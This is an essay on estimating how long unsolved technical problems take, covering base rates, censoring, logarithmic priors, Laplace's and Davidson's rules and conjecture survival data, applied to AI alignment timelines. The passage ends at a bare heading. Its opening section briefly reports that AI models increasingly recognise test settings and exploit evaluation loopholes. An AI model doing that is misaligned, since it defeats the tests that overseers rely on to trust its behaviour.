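# How long hard technical problems take to solve, and what the record implies for AI alignment

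## What counts as solving a problem, and how the time is measured

Hard technical problems take anything from months to centuries to solve, and the people working on one can seldom tell in advance which it will be. When a field has worked on a problem for years without success, the history of other problems may help an outsider estimate how much longer it will take. For many old problems, the literature records both the year somebody posed the question and the year somebody answered it.

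The question is urgent now because of AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. That last requirement accounts for much of the difficulty. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that it had become more common for AI models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well in tests may therefore behave differently in real use.

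Capabilities are what AI systems can do, whatever the aim, such as writing software, proving a theorem, or finding a security flaw in a bank's network. More capable systems are not automatically better aligned, because the same skill can be used to carry out good or bad instructions.

A safety method is of little use if it arrives after the systems that need it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for safety research to keep pace with capabilities. It judges that capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.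 How long governments can safely wait depends partly on how long a remedy takes to develop. Nobody can measure that directly, so forecasters have to rely on comparisons with other problems.

### Base rates, effort and the chance per year

A base rate is how often, or how fast, people have solved problems of a given kind in the past. If mathematicians settled two out of every hundred open conjectures each year, the base rate would be 2% a year, and a forecaster who knew nothing else about a particular conjecture would start from that figure. The reference class is the set of past problems that the forecaster judges similar enough to the present one to calculate a base rate from. The forecast depends heavily on this judgment. Someone who compares alignment to the old conjectures of number theory will expect a very different wait from someone who compares it to software engineering, even if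 both do the arithmetic correctly.

Some kinds of work have an obvious reference class. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay on problems of unknown difficulty for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of proofreading. Someone who has proofread single pages can predict quite well how long a 100,000-word book will take, because the differences between pages average out. A research question is harder to place because it only has to be answered once. Cotton-Barratt's examples are an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes), machine superintelligence, and a concrete description of human values, which is close to being part of the alignment problem. When he wrote, nobody had a good idea of how difficult these were, even to an order of magnitude. His rough test for such problems is that one would not give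 any tenfold range of effort, say from 1,000 to 10,000 units, more than a 30% chance of containing the true figure.

Splitting such a question into smaller ones does not usually make the forecast reliable. Cotton-Barratt points out that one part may contain nearly all the difficulty, in which case quick progress on the others helps very little. So a base rate for research problems may correct a guess that is off by a factor of ten, but it will not produce a schedule.

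Effort should be measured in person-years as well as calendar years, because a problem that took thirty years may have occupied a whole field throughout or only two people each summer. A person-year is one researcher working full time for one year. Twenty people who spend half their time on a problem for thirty years put in 300 person-years, while two people who spend two months a year on it over the same period put in ten. Cotton-Barratt treats the difficulty of a problem as a fixed quantity of resources, with no success before researchers reach that point and complete success once they do. He concedes that this is a simplification, because resources are not all alike and researchers can be lucky or unlucky. Figures in person-years are nearly always estimates, because journals print dates but hardly anyone logs hours.

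The hazard rate is the chance per year that someone will solve a problem that is still open. The term comes from medical statistics, where *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) defines it as the rate at which an event such as death or relapse occurs among people who have reached a given time without it. The rate can change over time. Among the 825 women with ovarian cancer in the paper's data, the risk of death was high in the first year after diagnosis and lower after that. The yearly chance of a solution probably also falls in any batch of research problems of mixed difficulty, even if researchers work as well as before, because they solve the easy ones early and the rest are harder on average. A new method can raise it again.

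### Four dates for one problem

Clark and colleagues advise anyone measuring the time to an event to define the event and give the start and end of the period under study. This is fairly easy in a study of cancer deaths, because the records contain a diagnosis and a death. Technical problems lack such obvious endpoints, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree by decades about how long one took to solve. It helps to record four dates: the years in which someone first stated the problem precisely, solved it in principle, solved it usably, and brought the solution into wide use. A usable solution is one that someone outside the research team can rely on for the original purpose at an acceptable cost.

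Fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while the data stay encrypted, has a clear enough history to serve as an example. *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, 1978) describes a hypothetical small loan company that keeps its records on another firm's computer. The company wants that computer to calculate its average loan size without the other firm's programmers being able to read the records. The paper lists the requirements for an encryption scheme that would allow this and gives some sample schemes, none of which Rivest considered "very satisfactory" in the discussion printed with the paper.

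In 2009 Craig Gentry published the first construction that could compute any function on encrypted data. This solved the problem in principle, but his *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* said there was still work to do to make such encryption truly practical. In January 2021 Microsoft added a feature to its Edge browser that checks saved passwords against a list of leaked ones without learning the passwords. Microsoft Research's *Password Monitor* called it a first consumer application of homomorphic encryption. By March 2025 Apple had several features using homomorphic encryption running on over a billion devices, according to *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*, a talk by Rishi and Mughees (2025) of Apple.

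| Date | What has to happen | Fully homomorphic encryption | Years since 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated precisely | Someone writes down what a solution must do | 1978 | 0 |
| Solved in principle | Someone produces a solution that works, at whatever cost | 2009 | 31 |
| Solved usably | Outsiders can rely on it for the original purpose at a bearable cost | 2021, for a narrow task | 43 |
| Solved in wide use | Large numbers of people use it as a matter of course | By 2025, for narrow tasks | 47 |

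Depending on how the time is measured, it is correct to say that the problem took 31, 43 or 47 years to solve. For someone who cares only about how long it took to turn a known construction into a product, the answer is 12 years.

Even these dates involve some judgement. The loan company wanted a computer that could answer all sorts of questions about its records. The Edge feature looks up a password in a list, and the uses Apple describes are also lookups: who is calling, which business sent an email, which landmark appears in a photograph. A strict reader could say that none of this serves the original purpose and leave the last two rows of the table blank. The starting date is also debatable. Cryptographers now usually demand stronger security than the 1978 paper asked for, and Gentry traces the stronger definition to a 1984 paper. Anyone who thinks the problem was not precise until then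 will count 25 years to the first construction instead of 31.

Medical researchers have run into the same trouble with a much-quoted number. People often say that research evidence takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, went back to three sources of the figure and found that each had measured something else:

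- Balas and Bohen went from original research to its use in practice, by adding together results from separate studies of separate stages. One of those results was a range of 6 to 13 years, and once Morris and colleagues took the range into account the total became 17 to 23.
- Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. Three of the five took 17 years, the others 13 and 21.
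- Wratschko went from the discovery of a drug to its sale, and 17 years was the top of a range that began at 10.

The three agree by coincidence. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research, and only one had followed the delay as far as implementation. The choice of lag affects the estimated financial return on research. An earlier analysis of British heart disease research, which two of them worked on, assumed a lag of 17 years and put the yearly return from better health at 9%. A lag of 10 years gave a return of 13%, and a lag of 25 years gave 6%.

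For a safety technology, the later dates matter most. A method that works in principle protects nobody if developers cannot afford it or do not adopt it. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They consider the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse images comparatively mature, and think the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard for users to remove. A forecaster who compared the year when an alignment method first works in principle with the year when powerful systems enter general use would be too optimistic about whether alignment will be ready in time.

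### The problems that are still open

Suppose the forecaster has settled on a pair of dates and collected a reference class of ten problems. Researchers solved five of them, after an average of 20 years, and the other five are still open after 80 years. The forecaster would naturally average the solution times, which gives 20 years because the five open problems have no solution time and are left out.

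That is far too short, because the calculation leaves out the problems that have taken longest. This is selection bias, an error that arises because the problems in the record are not a fair sample. Even if all five open problems were solved tomorrow, the average over all ten would be 50 years, and it rises with every year that any of them stays open.

A better estimate counts the years that all ten problems were open. The solved problems contribute 5 × 20 = 100 years and the unsolved ones 5 × 80 = 400. Five solutions in 500 problem-years give a hazard rate of 0.01, or 1% a year. If that rate is constant, the formulas in NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, give a mean wait of 1/0.01 = 100 years and a median of 0.693/0.01, or about 69 years. The mean is five times the naive figure of 20 years.

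The rate may not be constant. At a steady 1% a year, the problems solved within the first 80 years would have taken about 35 years on average, but in the example they took 20. Five cases are too few to prove anything, but the gap is what one would expect if the easier problems were solved first. If so, the five unsolved problems have a yearly chance of being solved below 1%, and the estimate of 100 years is too short for them.

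Statisticians call an observation "censored" when it ends before the event has happened. Clark and colleagues note that censored times underestimate the true time to the event, and Prinja, Gupta and Verma (2010) explain in *Censoring in Clinical Trials* that censoring rules out the usual averages for survival times. The distortion is worst for young problems. Of the problems posed ten years ago, only those solved in less than ten years have a solution time, so a record full of recent problems will make research look fast. Cotton-Barratt hoped to calibrate his estimates on a very broad class of successfully solved problems, but even a broad sample chosen that way would have this bias.

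Counting the open problems corrects the error only if the forecaster knows about them. The standard methods also assume, as Clark and colleagues explain, that cases which stop being tracked have the same prospects as those that remain. This assumption fails in a clinical trial when patients withdraw because they are getting worse, and in research when people abandon a problem because it looks hopeless and stop writing about it, so that later historians don't count it. Other omissions make solution times look too long. A question answered in the week it comes up seldom gets a name or a place on a list, and lists of famous open problems over-represent those that take long to solve, since a problem usually has to go unsolved for some time before it becomes famous. The direction of the error therefore depends on who compiled the record and why, which a forecaster has to check for each collection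 of problems before taking a rate from it.

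## Formulas for estimating the time left on an unsolved problem

Dividing solutions by problem-years, as in the example with ten problems, works when a forecaster has a batch of comparable problems. Often the forecaster has only one, and knows little about it except how much work people have already put in without success. Several formulas use that amount of work to estimate a probability of success. Each needs a prior, meaning the probabilities a forecaster would have assigned before seeing any evidence, and the results differ mostly because of the choice of prior.

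### Spreading the difficulty over orders of magnitude

Call the difficulty of the problem D, the total effort at which it gives way. A forecaster who does not know D even to within a factor of ten has little reason to think it lies between 1,000 and 2,000 person-years rather than between 10,000 and 20,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D. The range runs from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most it could plausibly take. The chance of a solution by the time total effort reaches z is then

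P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If x is 100 person-years and y is 1,000,000, the range covers four factors of ten, and each gets a quarter of the probability. Each doubling of effort gets ln 2/ln 10,000, or 7.5%. These are logarithmic returns: every doubling of the total brings the same gain, although each one costs twice as much as the one before.

Suppose researchers have spent 10,000 person-years and failed. D must be larger than that, so the forecaster rules out every value below 10,000 and spreads the probability over the rest. The chance of success in the next doubling of total effort becomes ln 2/ln 100 = 0.693/4.605, or about 15%. The chance reaches 50% at a total of 100,000 person-years. A field of 500 full-time researchers would take 20 years to complete the next doubling and 180 years to reach even odds.

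The upper limit y is a guess, but the result does not depend on it very strongly. Raising y a thousandfold, from 100,000 to 100,000,000, lowers the chance for the next doubling by a factor of four, from 30% to 7.5%.

The chance of success per doubling of effort rises as failures accumulate, because the known upper limit gets closer. It is 18% after 20,000 person-years without success. The chance of success from one more person-year, which Cotton-Barratt gives as 1/(z × ln(y/z)), falls over the same stretch of work from 1 in 46,000 to 1 in 78,000.

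A forecaster who has no idea of the upper limit can leave it out. Complete ignorance of scale leads to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of success from one extra unit of effort is α/z, where z is the effort spent so far. The constant α sets how quickly the chance of continued failure shrinks. The chance of success over a doubling of effort is 1 − 2^(−α), however long people have been failing. This is 50% when α is 1 and about 15% when α is 0.24. Cotton-Barratt saw no way to work out α from first principles, and thought most people would find it easier to judge an upper limit.

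Both versions give wrong estimates when the forecaster has relevant information that they leave out. If a project includes a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work, D cannot be below 1,000 and may well be just above it. If a slow method is sure to solve the problem with 100,000 units of work, much of the probability should be at that figure.

Some problems are impossible, and neither version allows for this. Suppose the forecaster in the example had started with a 20% chance that no solution exists. After 10,000 person-years without a solution, half of the range from 100 to 1,000,000 has been ruled out on a log scale, so the 80% weight on "solvable" has fallen to 40%, while the weight on "impossible" is still 20%. The chance that the problem is impossible is now one in three, and the chance of solving it within the next doubling of effort is 10% instead of 15%.

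The formula fails in a third way when researchers can see how far they have to go. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of fusion, where nobody thinks that spending another $100 today will solve the problem, yet the formula gives it some chance. He considers this a minor flaw when deciding how much to spend. It is more serious for anyone estimating when a problem will be solved, because the formula puts too much probability on the next few years.

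### From one problem to a whole field

The logarithm describes what a forecaster should believe about one problem. Cotton-Barratt argues that the actual output of a field with many different problems should follow the same curve. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns.

A field might have ten problems that take about 10 units of work each, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000. Solving the first group takes about 100 units, the second 1,000 and the third 10,000. If the harder problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, each tenfold increase in work yields about the same benefit.

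The argument assumes that the difficulties of problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and have little to do with the benefits of solving them. It also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, since such a discovery would make the field's output jump. Alignment or fusion may violate this last assumption if most of the value comes from one complete solution. Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model for such cases.

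The order in which researchers tackle the problems matters less than one might expect. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly logarithmic returns both when researchers have perfect knowledge and start with the problems that have the best ratio of benefit to cost, and when they have no knowledge and work on everything in parallel.

He tested the parallel case on a spreadsheet. The field has 100 equally valuable problems, starting at difficulty 1, with each 5% harder than the last. The hardest has difficulty 125, and all of them together take about 2,610 units of effort (his figure of 2,484 leaves out the last problem). The field has solved 16 problems after 200 units, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. If returns were exactly logarithmic, an extra unit would achieve a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200, and half as much after 2,000 as after 1,000. In the spreadsheet, it achieves about a quarter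 as much in the first comparison and about 70% as much in the second.

His set-up shows the same pattern for other totals. Doubling the effort from 250 to 500 units solves 17 more problems, the next doubling solves another 20, and the one after that another 23. The gains grow because researchers have fewer problems left to divide their time between. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, because a field that makes progress usually finds new questions. In a version with 200 problems, the field is further from running out of them, and the value of an extra unit of effort falls by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to the predicted 2.

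The main consequence for a forecaster is that a field with constant staff should slow down. If it makes some amount of progress in its first ten years, it needs another ten years to make that much again, then twenty, then forty. Steady progress requires steady percentage growth in total effort. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and a forecaster may not know which stage a young field has reached.

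### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace modeled repeated trials rather than a hidden threshold. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed a fixed but unknown chance p of a sunrise each day and treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The answer is (N+1)/(N+2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

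Applied to research, the rule counts failures instead of successes, and after m years of failure the chance of success in the next year is 1/(m+2). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. People usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

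Davidson thinks 20% is too high because the same rule gives implausibly high odds for 1956. With no failures yet, the formula gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and 91% within ten years, which is unrealistic for such ambitious research. This excess optimism carries over into every later forecast, since only the number of failures so far lowers the rule's estimate.

The result also depends on the length of a trial. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%, and with monthly trials it rises to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction. If a problem has stayed open for T years, the corrected chance of solving it in the next t years is t/(T+t), whatever the unit of time. For T = 64 and t = 16 this is again 20%, so the estimate is still optimistic even though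 it no longer depends on trial length. The formula is equivalent to a Pareto distribution with α = 1, and it implies even odds that the remaining wait is no longer than the wait so far.

Treating every value of p as equally likely also gives no special weight to "never". Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an online explanation of the rule, suggests that even Laplace should perhaps have thought "always" and "never" especially likely. This hardly matters for sunrises after 5,000 years of records, but it matters a lot for research problems because some have no solution.

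### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials and made four of Laplace's choices adjustable:

- the start date, from which failures begin to count (1956 for AGI)
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year of serious work
- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success assigned to the first trial before any failure
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast failures lower that chance.

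If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after m failures is 1/(N + m/v). Davidson prefers v between 0.5 and 1. If the chance starts at 1/100, 50 failures lower it to 1/150 when v is 1. When v is 0.1, they lower it to 1/600, which he finds too large a reaction to a result that was never very surprising. When v is 10, they lower it only to 1/105.

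With one virtual success the yearly chances combine neatly. The chance of failing next year is (N+m−1)/(N+m), the chance of failing the year after is (N+m)/(N+m+1), and so on. When these are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, which leaves

P(solved within the next n years) = n/(N + m + n − 1)

Davidson's central choice for AGI was N = 300. With m = 64 and n = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, the figure in his report. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, which gives 16/81, or about 20%.

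The formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 years. It can also be used to find N from the record of similar problems. If a share P of a fair sample were solved within n years, then N = 1 + n(1−P)/P. Davidson illustrates this with an invented statistic, that 25% of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years, which gives N = 61.

Past failures lower the estimate much less here than in Laplace's rule. Sixty-four failed years lower a first-trial probability of 1/2 to 1/66, but they lower 1/300 only to 1/364. If someone already expected a problem to take centuries, a few decades of failure change their estimate little. For the same reason, the start date matters little once N is large. With N = 300, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%, and counting from 1650 lowers it to 2.3%.

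The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial, which again assumes logarithmic returns. He estimated that the AI field was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole. More trials therefore fit into each year, and the estimate for 2036 rose to 8%. Counting increases in computing power gave about 15%. His final estimate averages these approaches and includes a 10% prior chance that AGI is impossible. It was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

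### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Everything now depends on N, and Davidson took it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
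| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The second class guards against over-optimism. If fields are pursuing ten transformative technologies at once, a high first-trial probability for each would imply many more breakthroughs than Davidson expects. The third class is based on a count of two transformative developments in all of history. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

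Davidson reports 11 examples in the class he trusts most, with a median completion time of 75 years. His supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, gives the dates. The median is 75 if DNA is counted twice, once for each of the two end points he names.

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong nuclear force unknown, 1930 | Atom bomb, 1945 | 15 |
| Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Relationship of DNA, RNA and proteins understood, 1957 | 30 |
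| Infections treated mostly by folklore, 1900 | Most of today's antibiotic classes on the market, 1962 | 62 |
| No sustained powered flight, 1900 | Moon landing and jumbo jet, 1969 | 69 |
| First general-purpose digital computer, 1945 | Three billion internet users, 2015 | 70 |
| Electrons and quanta unknown, 1895 | Standard model of particle physics, 1970 | 75 |
| Start of electrification in the US and Britain, 1880 | End of the process, 1960 | 80 |
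| Lavoisier's list of elements, 1789 | Mendeleev's periodic table, 1871 | 82 |
| Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Rapid sequencing, synthesis and editing, 2020 | 93 |
| First solar panel, 1881 | 2.6% of the world's electricity, 2017 | 136 |
| First commercial steam engine, 1712 | 80% of power in the US, 1860 | 148 |

These waits are of different kinds. The steam engine's wait is measured from a machine that customers were already buying to wide use. The physicists' wait is measured from a time before anyone could have described the standard model to the arrival of a theory. The median of 75 years therefore has the same weakness as the 17-year figure from medicine. The reference class is supposed to contain waits that start when a field sets itself the goal it later reaches, and few of the starting dates mark such a year.

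Every entry is also a success. Davidson acknowledges this selection bias and allows for it by dividing the first-trial probability in his cautious estimate by three. He argues against a larger reduction because most experts consider AGI feasible and a field without prospects would probably not have kept up a serious effort for so long. Both points are reasonable, but the factor of three is a guess, because he had no list of failures to count. A footnote in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (the same report, under its funder's new name) records less favorable comparisons that reviewers proposed, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply.

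Davidson calls all his arguments for the first-trial probability "fairly weak" and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He points out that the framework ignores evidence of how close researchers are to AGI, and so gives too high a chance for the next few years. He worries less about the assumption of a constant chance per trial. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, the early chances were much lower, but after a few decades the two approaches agreed to within a factor of two.

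### How much problems differ in tractability

If all problems responded about equally to effort, a poor choice of reference class would cause only limited error in the estimate. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that problems differ less in this respect than people think. He defines tractability as the expected share of a problem solved by doubling the resources spent on it, and takes 10% as typical. A problem ten times less tractable would yield 1% per doubling, so a thousand times the resources would solve only about a tenth of it. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are more tractable than that, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when he wrote. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be solved after a single doubling, and people seldom leave such problems unsolved.

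Cotton-Barratt's formula helps to explain the narrow range. At the outset, the chance per doubling is ln 2/ln(y/x), where x and y are the lower and upper limits. A chance of 10% corresponds to limits that differ by a factor of about a thousand. For a chance of 1%, they would have to differ by a factor of 2^100, or about thirty orders of magnitude, and hardly anyone is that uncertain about a research problem. A forecaster therefore needs some specific knowledge about the problem to justify a very low chance.

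Kwa lists several kinds of knowledge that would be enough. The laws of physics may forbid a solution, or nobody may have a plan of attack, and he thinks both could be true of teleportation. Some jobs have no diminishing returns, such as clearing a pile of rubbish, where each lorry removes as much as the last. A commenter on his post added the example of the Covid-19 vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced and distributed one, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

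Other commenters disagreed about how much past failure should lower the estimated chance of success. One imagined a school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty, and put the chance of success in the next 100 hours above 1% even if the problem looks very hard. Another replied that a student who cannot get hints or learn new material has probably tried everything they know by then, so a figure below 1% would be reasonable. The lower figure seems the better guide for a field that keeps applying the same methods, and the higher one for a field that is still acquiring new methods.

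A more general objection is that some problems are either nearly certain to be solved or nearly impossible, and the forecaster cannot tell which. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of a campaigner who sees even odds that a city council will pass a bill. Lobbying may help if the councillors are undecided, but it is nearly useless if they will all follow a mayor who has already decided, and the odds look even to the campaigner in both cases.

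In Forethought's model, a unit of effort raises the true chance of success p by c × p(1−p), where c measures how much influence the effort has. If p is known to be 50%, the gain is 0.25c. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average is still 50%, but the expected gain is 0.0099c, about 25 times smaller. Forethought applied the model to whether humanity reaches a very good future, and found that allowing for uncertainty about p cut the expected effect of effort by about 60%. The calculation holds c fixed, but Forethought concedes that c varies enormously between problems, which makes it hard to use the model to compare, for example, proving a theorem with building a reactor.

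For estimating a wait, the same uncertainty makes failure much more discouraging. Take a problem that is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% chance of solution each year, or impossible. After 20 failed years, the probability that it is easy has fallen from 50% to 11%, and the chance of a solution in the next 20 years is about 10%. The other formulas give quite different answers for the same 20 years of failure, assuming that effort stays constant:

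| Assumption before work began | Chance of success in the next 20 years |
|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, with yearly trials | 49% |
| Davidson's formula, N = 50 | 22% |
| Flat logarithmic prior, upper limit 100 times the effort so far | 15% |
| Half easy, half impossible | 10% |
| Davidson's formula, N = 300 | 6% |

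## Mathematical conjectures: the largest set of dated problems

Davidson found mathematical conjectures the least informative reference class, but they are the largest set of hard problems with known dates. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Its author normally publishes it, and whoever settles it publishes a proof or a counterexample. In principle, a historian can therefore look up when a conjecture was stated and when it was settled, without having to judge when a solution became usable.

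Three studies have estimated a rate from such dates. Two applied their rates to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook posed the question in 1971, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

### From dates to a survival curve

Dividing solutions by problem-years gives a single rate and assumes that it stays constant. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to study patient survival, estimates the share of problems still unsolved at each age without that assumption. It includes open problems by counting each one up to its current age.

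Take six conjectures. Mathematicians solved three of them, after 10, 30 and 60 years, and the other three are still open at the ages of 20, 50 and 90. The method has four steps:

1. Line up the conjectures by age, so that each starts at year 0 whatever its calendar date.
2. At each age at which a solution arrived, count the conjectures that had stayed open until then.
3. Work out what share of these stayed open beyond that age.
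4. Multiply this share by the shares from all the earlier solutions.

| Age at solution | Conjectures open until then | Share that stayed open | Estimated share still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 30 years | 4 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 60 years | 2 | 1/2 | 31% |

The conjecture that is now 20 years old counts in the first row and then drops out, since nobody knows whether it will still be open at 30. The median wait is 60 years, when the estimated share still open falls below half. Averaging only the three solved cases would give 33 years. The far end of such a curve is always its least reliable part because it rests on the fewest cases, and the final step here has just two.

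If the curve falls by about the same percentage every year, it is close to an exponential, and its half-life is enough to describe it.

### Three estimates

Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland made the first estimate in *New Scientist* in December 2010. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) reports that Arbesman and Courtland took 18 solved problems, calculated the share solved by each age, and concluded that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. The problem would be 53 years old by then, so presumably about half of the 18 were solved within 53 years.

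A reader objected on the magazine's website that the analysis covered only solved problems. This is the selection bias that turned 100 years into 20 in the ten-problem example. A letter to the magazine argued that using a single distribution for several centuries assumes that mathematics works at the same pace throughout, although the number of mathematicians had grown a great deal and their tools had improved.

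Hisano and Sornette, at ETH Zurich, tried to address both objections. They found usable dates for 144 of the roughly 160 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, 60 of which had been solved by January 2012. The number of conjectures had been growing by about 2% a year, while world population, their stand-in for the number of mathematicians, had grown by about 1.8% a year.

This growth distorts the record even when the dates are correct. Only an old conjecture can have had a long wait, and there are few old conjectures. In their formula, a wait of t years appears with a weight of e^(−0.02t), so waits of 100 years have only 14% of the weight they should have. If every open conjecture had a 1% chance of being solved each year, the true average wait would be 100 years, but the average wait among solved conjectures in the record would be only 33 years.

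To get around this, Hisano and Sornette simulated catalogues of conjectures that grew at the observed pace and looked for the solution rate that best reproduced the real data. They first removed all waits shorter than 20 years, because too many short-lived conjectures seemed to be missing, which left 42 solved and 80 open. The best fit was a rate of 0.01 a year. A hand calculation gives nearly the same result. In a catalogue that grows by 2% a year, the ratio of solved to open problems settles at the solution rate divided by 0.02, so a ratio of 42 to 80 gives a rate of 0.0105.

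They had too little data to tell whether the rate changes with a problem's age. They chose an exponential curve, which has a constant rate, mainly for its simplicity. It fitted slightly better than some alternatives, but the difference was not significant. One alternative was a lognormal curve, on which old problems become harder to solve. For a conjecture open for 300 years, the lognormal curve implies a rate of about 0.5% a year, half the exponential figure.

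For P versus NP they estimated a 41% chance of a solution by 2024. They mention an allowance for the growing number of mathematicians but do not show the calculation. A constant rate of 1% a year over the whole period from 1971 to 2024 also gives 41%, since 1 − e^(−0.53) = 0.41. That would be the right figure for a forecast made in 1971, but by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those 53 years, and the same rate gives only 11% for the remaining 12. A rate that started at 1% in 2012 and grew with world population would add a percentage point or two. To reach 41% in 12 years, the rate would have to be above 4% a year.

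Nobody had settled whether P equals NP by 2024. The question was still open on 24 November 2026, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he was 96% confident that P does not equal NP. Four days later, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described it as unsolved. This is only weak evidence against either forecast, because an event with a 41% or 50% chance fails to happen about half the time.

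The third estimate comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its staff collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the Kaplan-Meier curve closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. This implies a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year (0.693/117) and a mean wait of 169 years. The hazard rate matches the first-trial probability of about 1/170 that Davidson gave for conjectures.

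The two rates, 0.6% and 1%, differ by less than a factor of two. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies drew on Wikipedia and must share many conjectures.

### What the record leaves out

Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that had lasted between a few years and a few decades, because few of these become famous enough for an encyclopedia. A rate taken from famous conjectures is therefore too low for the ordinary questions mathematicians routinely pose and answer.

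Other gaps push the estimate in the opposite direction. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually proved it, and that very recent solutions are fresh in people's minds. Nobody has measured these effects.

The dates can also be wrong, because a problem listed as open may already have been solved. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in scattered papers and letters, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how people went through the list with AI models. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that, of 700 problems the site listed as open, it had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In December 2025 a student had posted a proof of another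 problem, then learned that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. A survival curve would have counted that problem as open for 48 years after it was solved.

It is also unclear how much work went into each problem. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reprints a comment in which someone in the field joked about problems that only one person had seriously tried in the past decade. Such a conjecture can be open for 50 years but have received only two or three person-years of attention.

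The growing number of mathematicians is hard to allow for. If the effort spent on each conjecture grew by 1.8% a year while the yearly chance of a solution stayed at 1%, each person-year achieved less and less. This is the Pareto pattern with α = 0.01/0.018, or about 0.56, which gives a 32% chance of success for each doubling of total effort. But the number of conjectures grew about as fast as the population, so mathematicians may have spread out over more problems. In that case, the effort per conjecture stayed level and the record shows no diminishing returns. The dates fit both explanations, and we would need a record of hours worked to tell which is right.

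### Lists drawn up in advance

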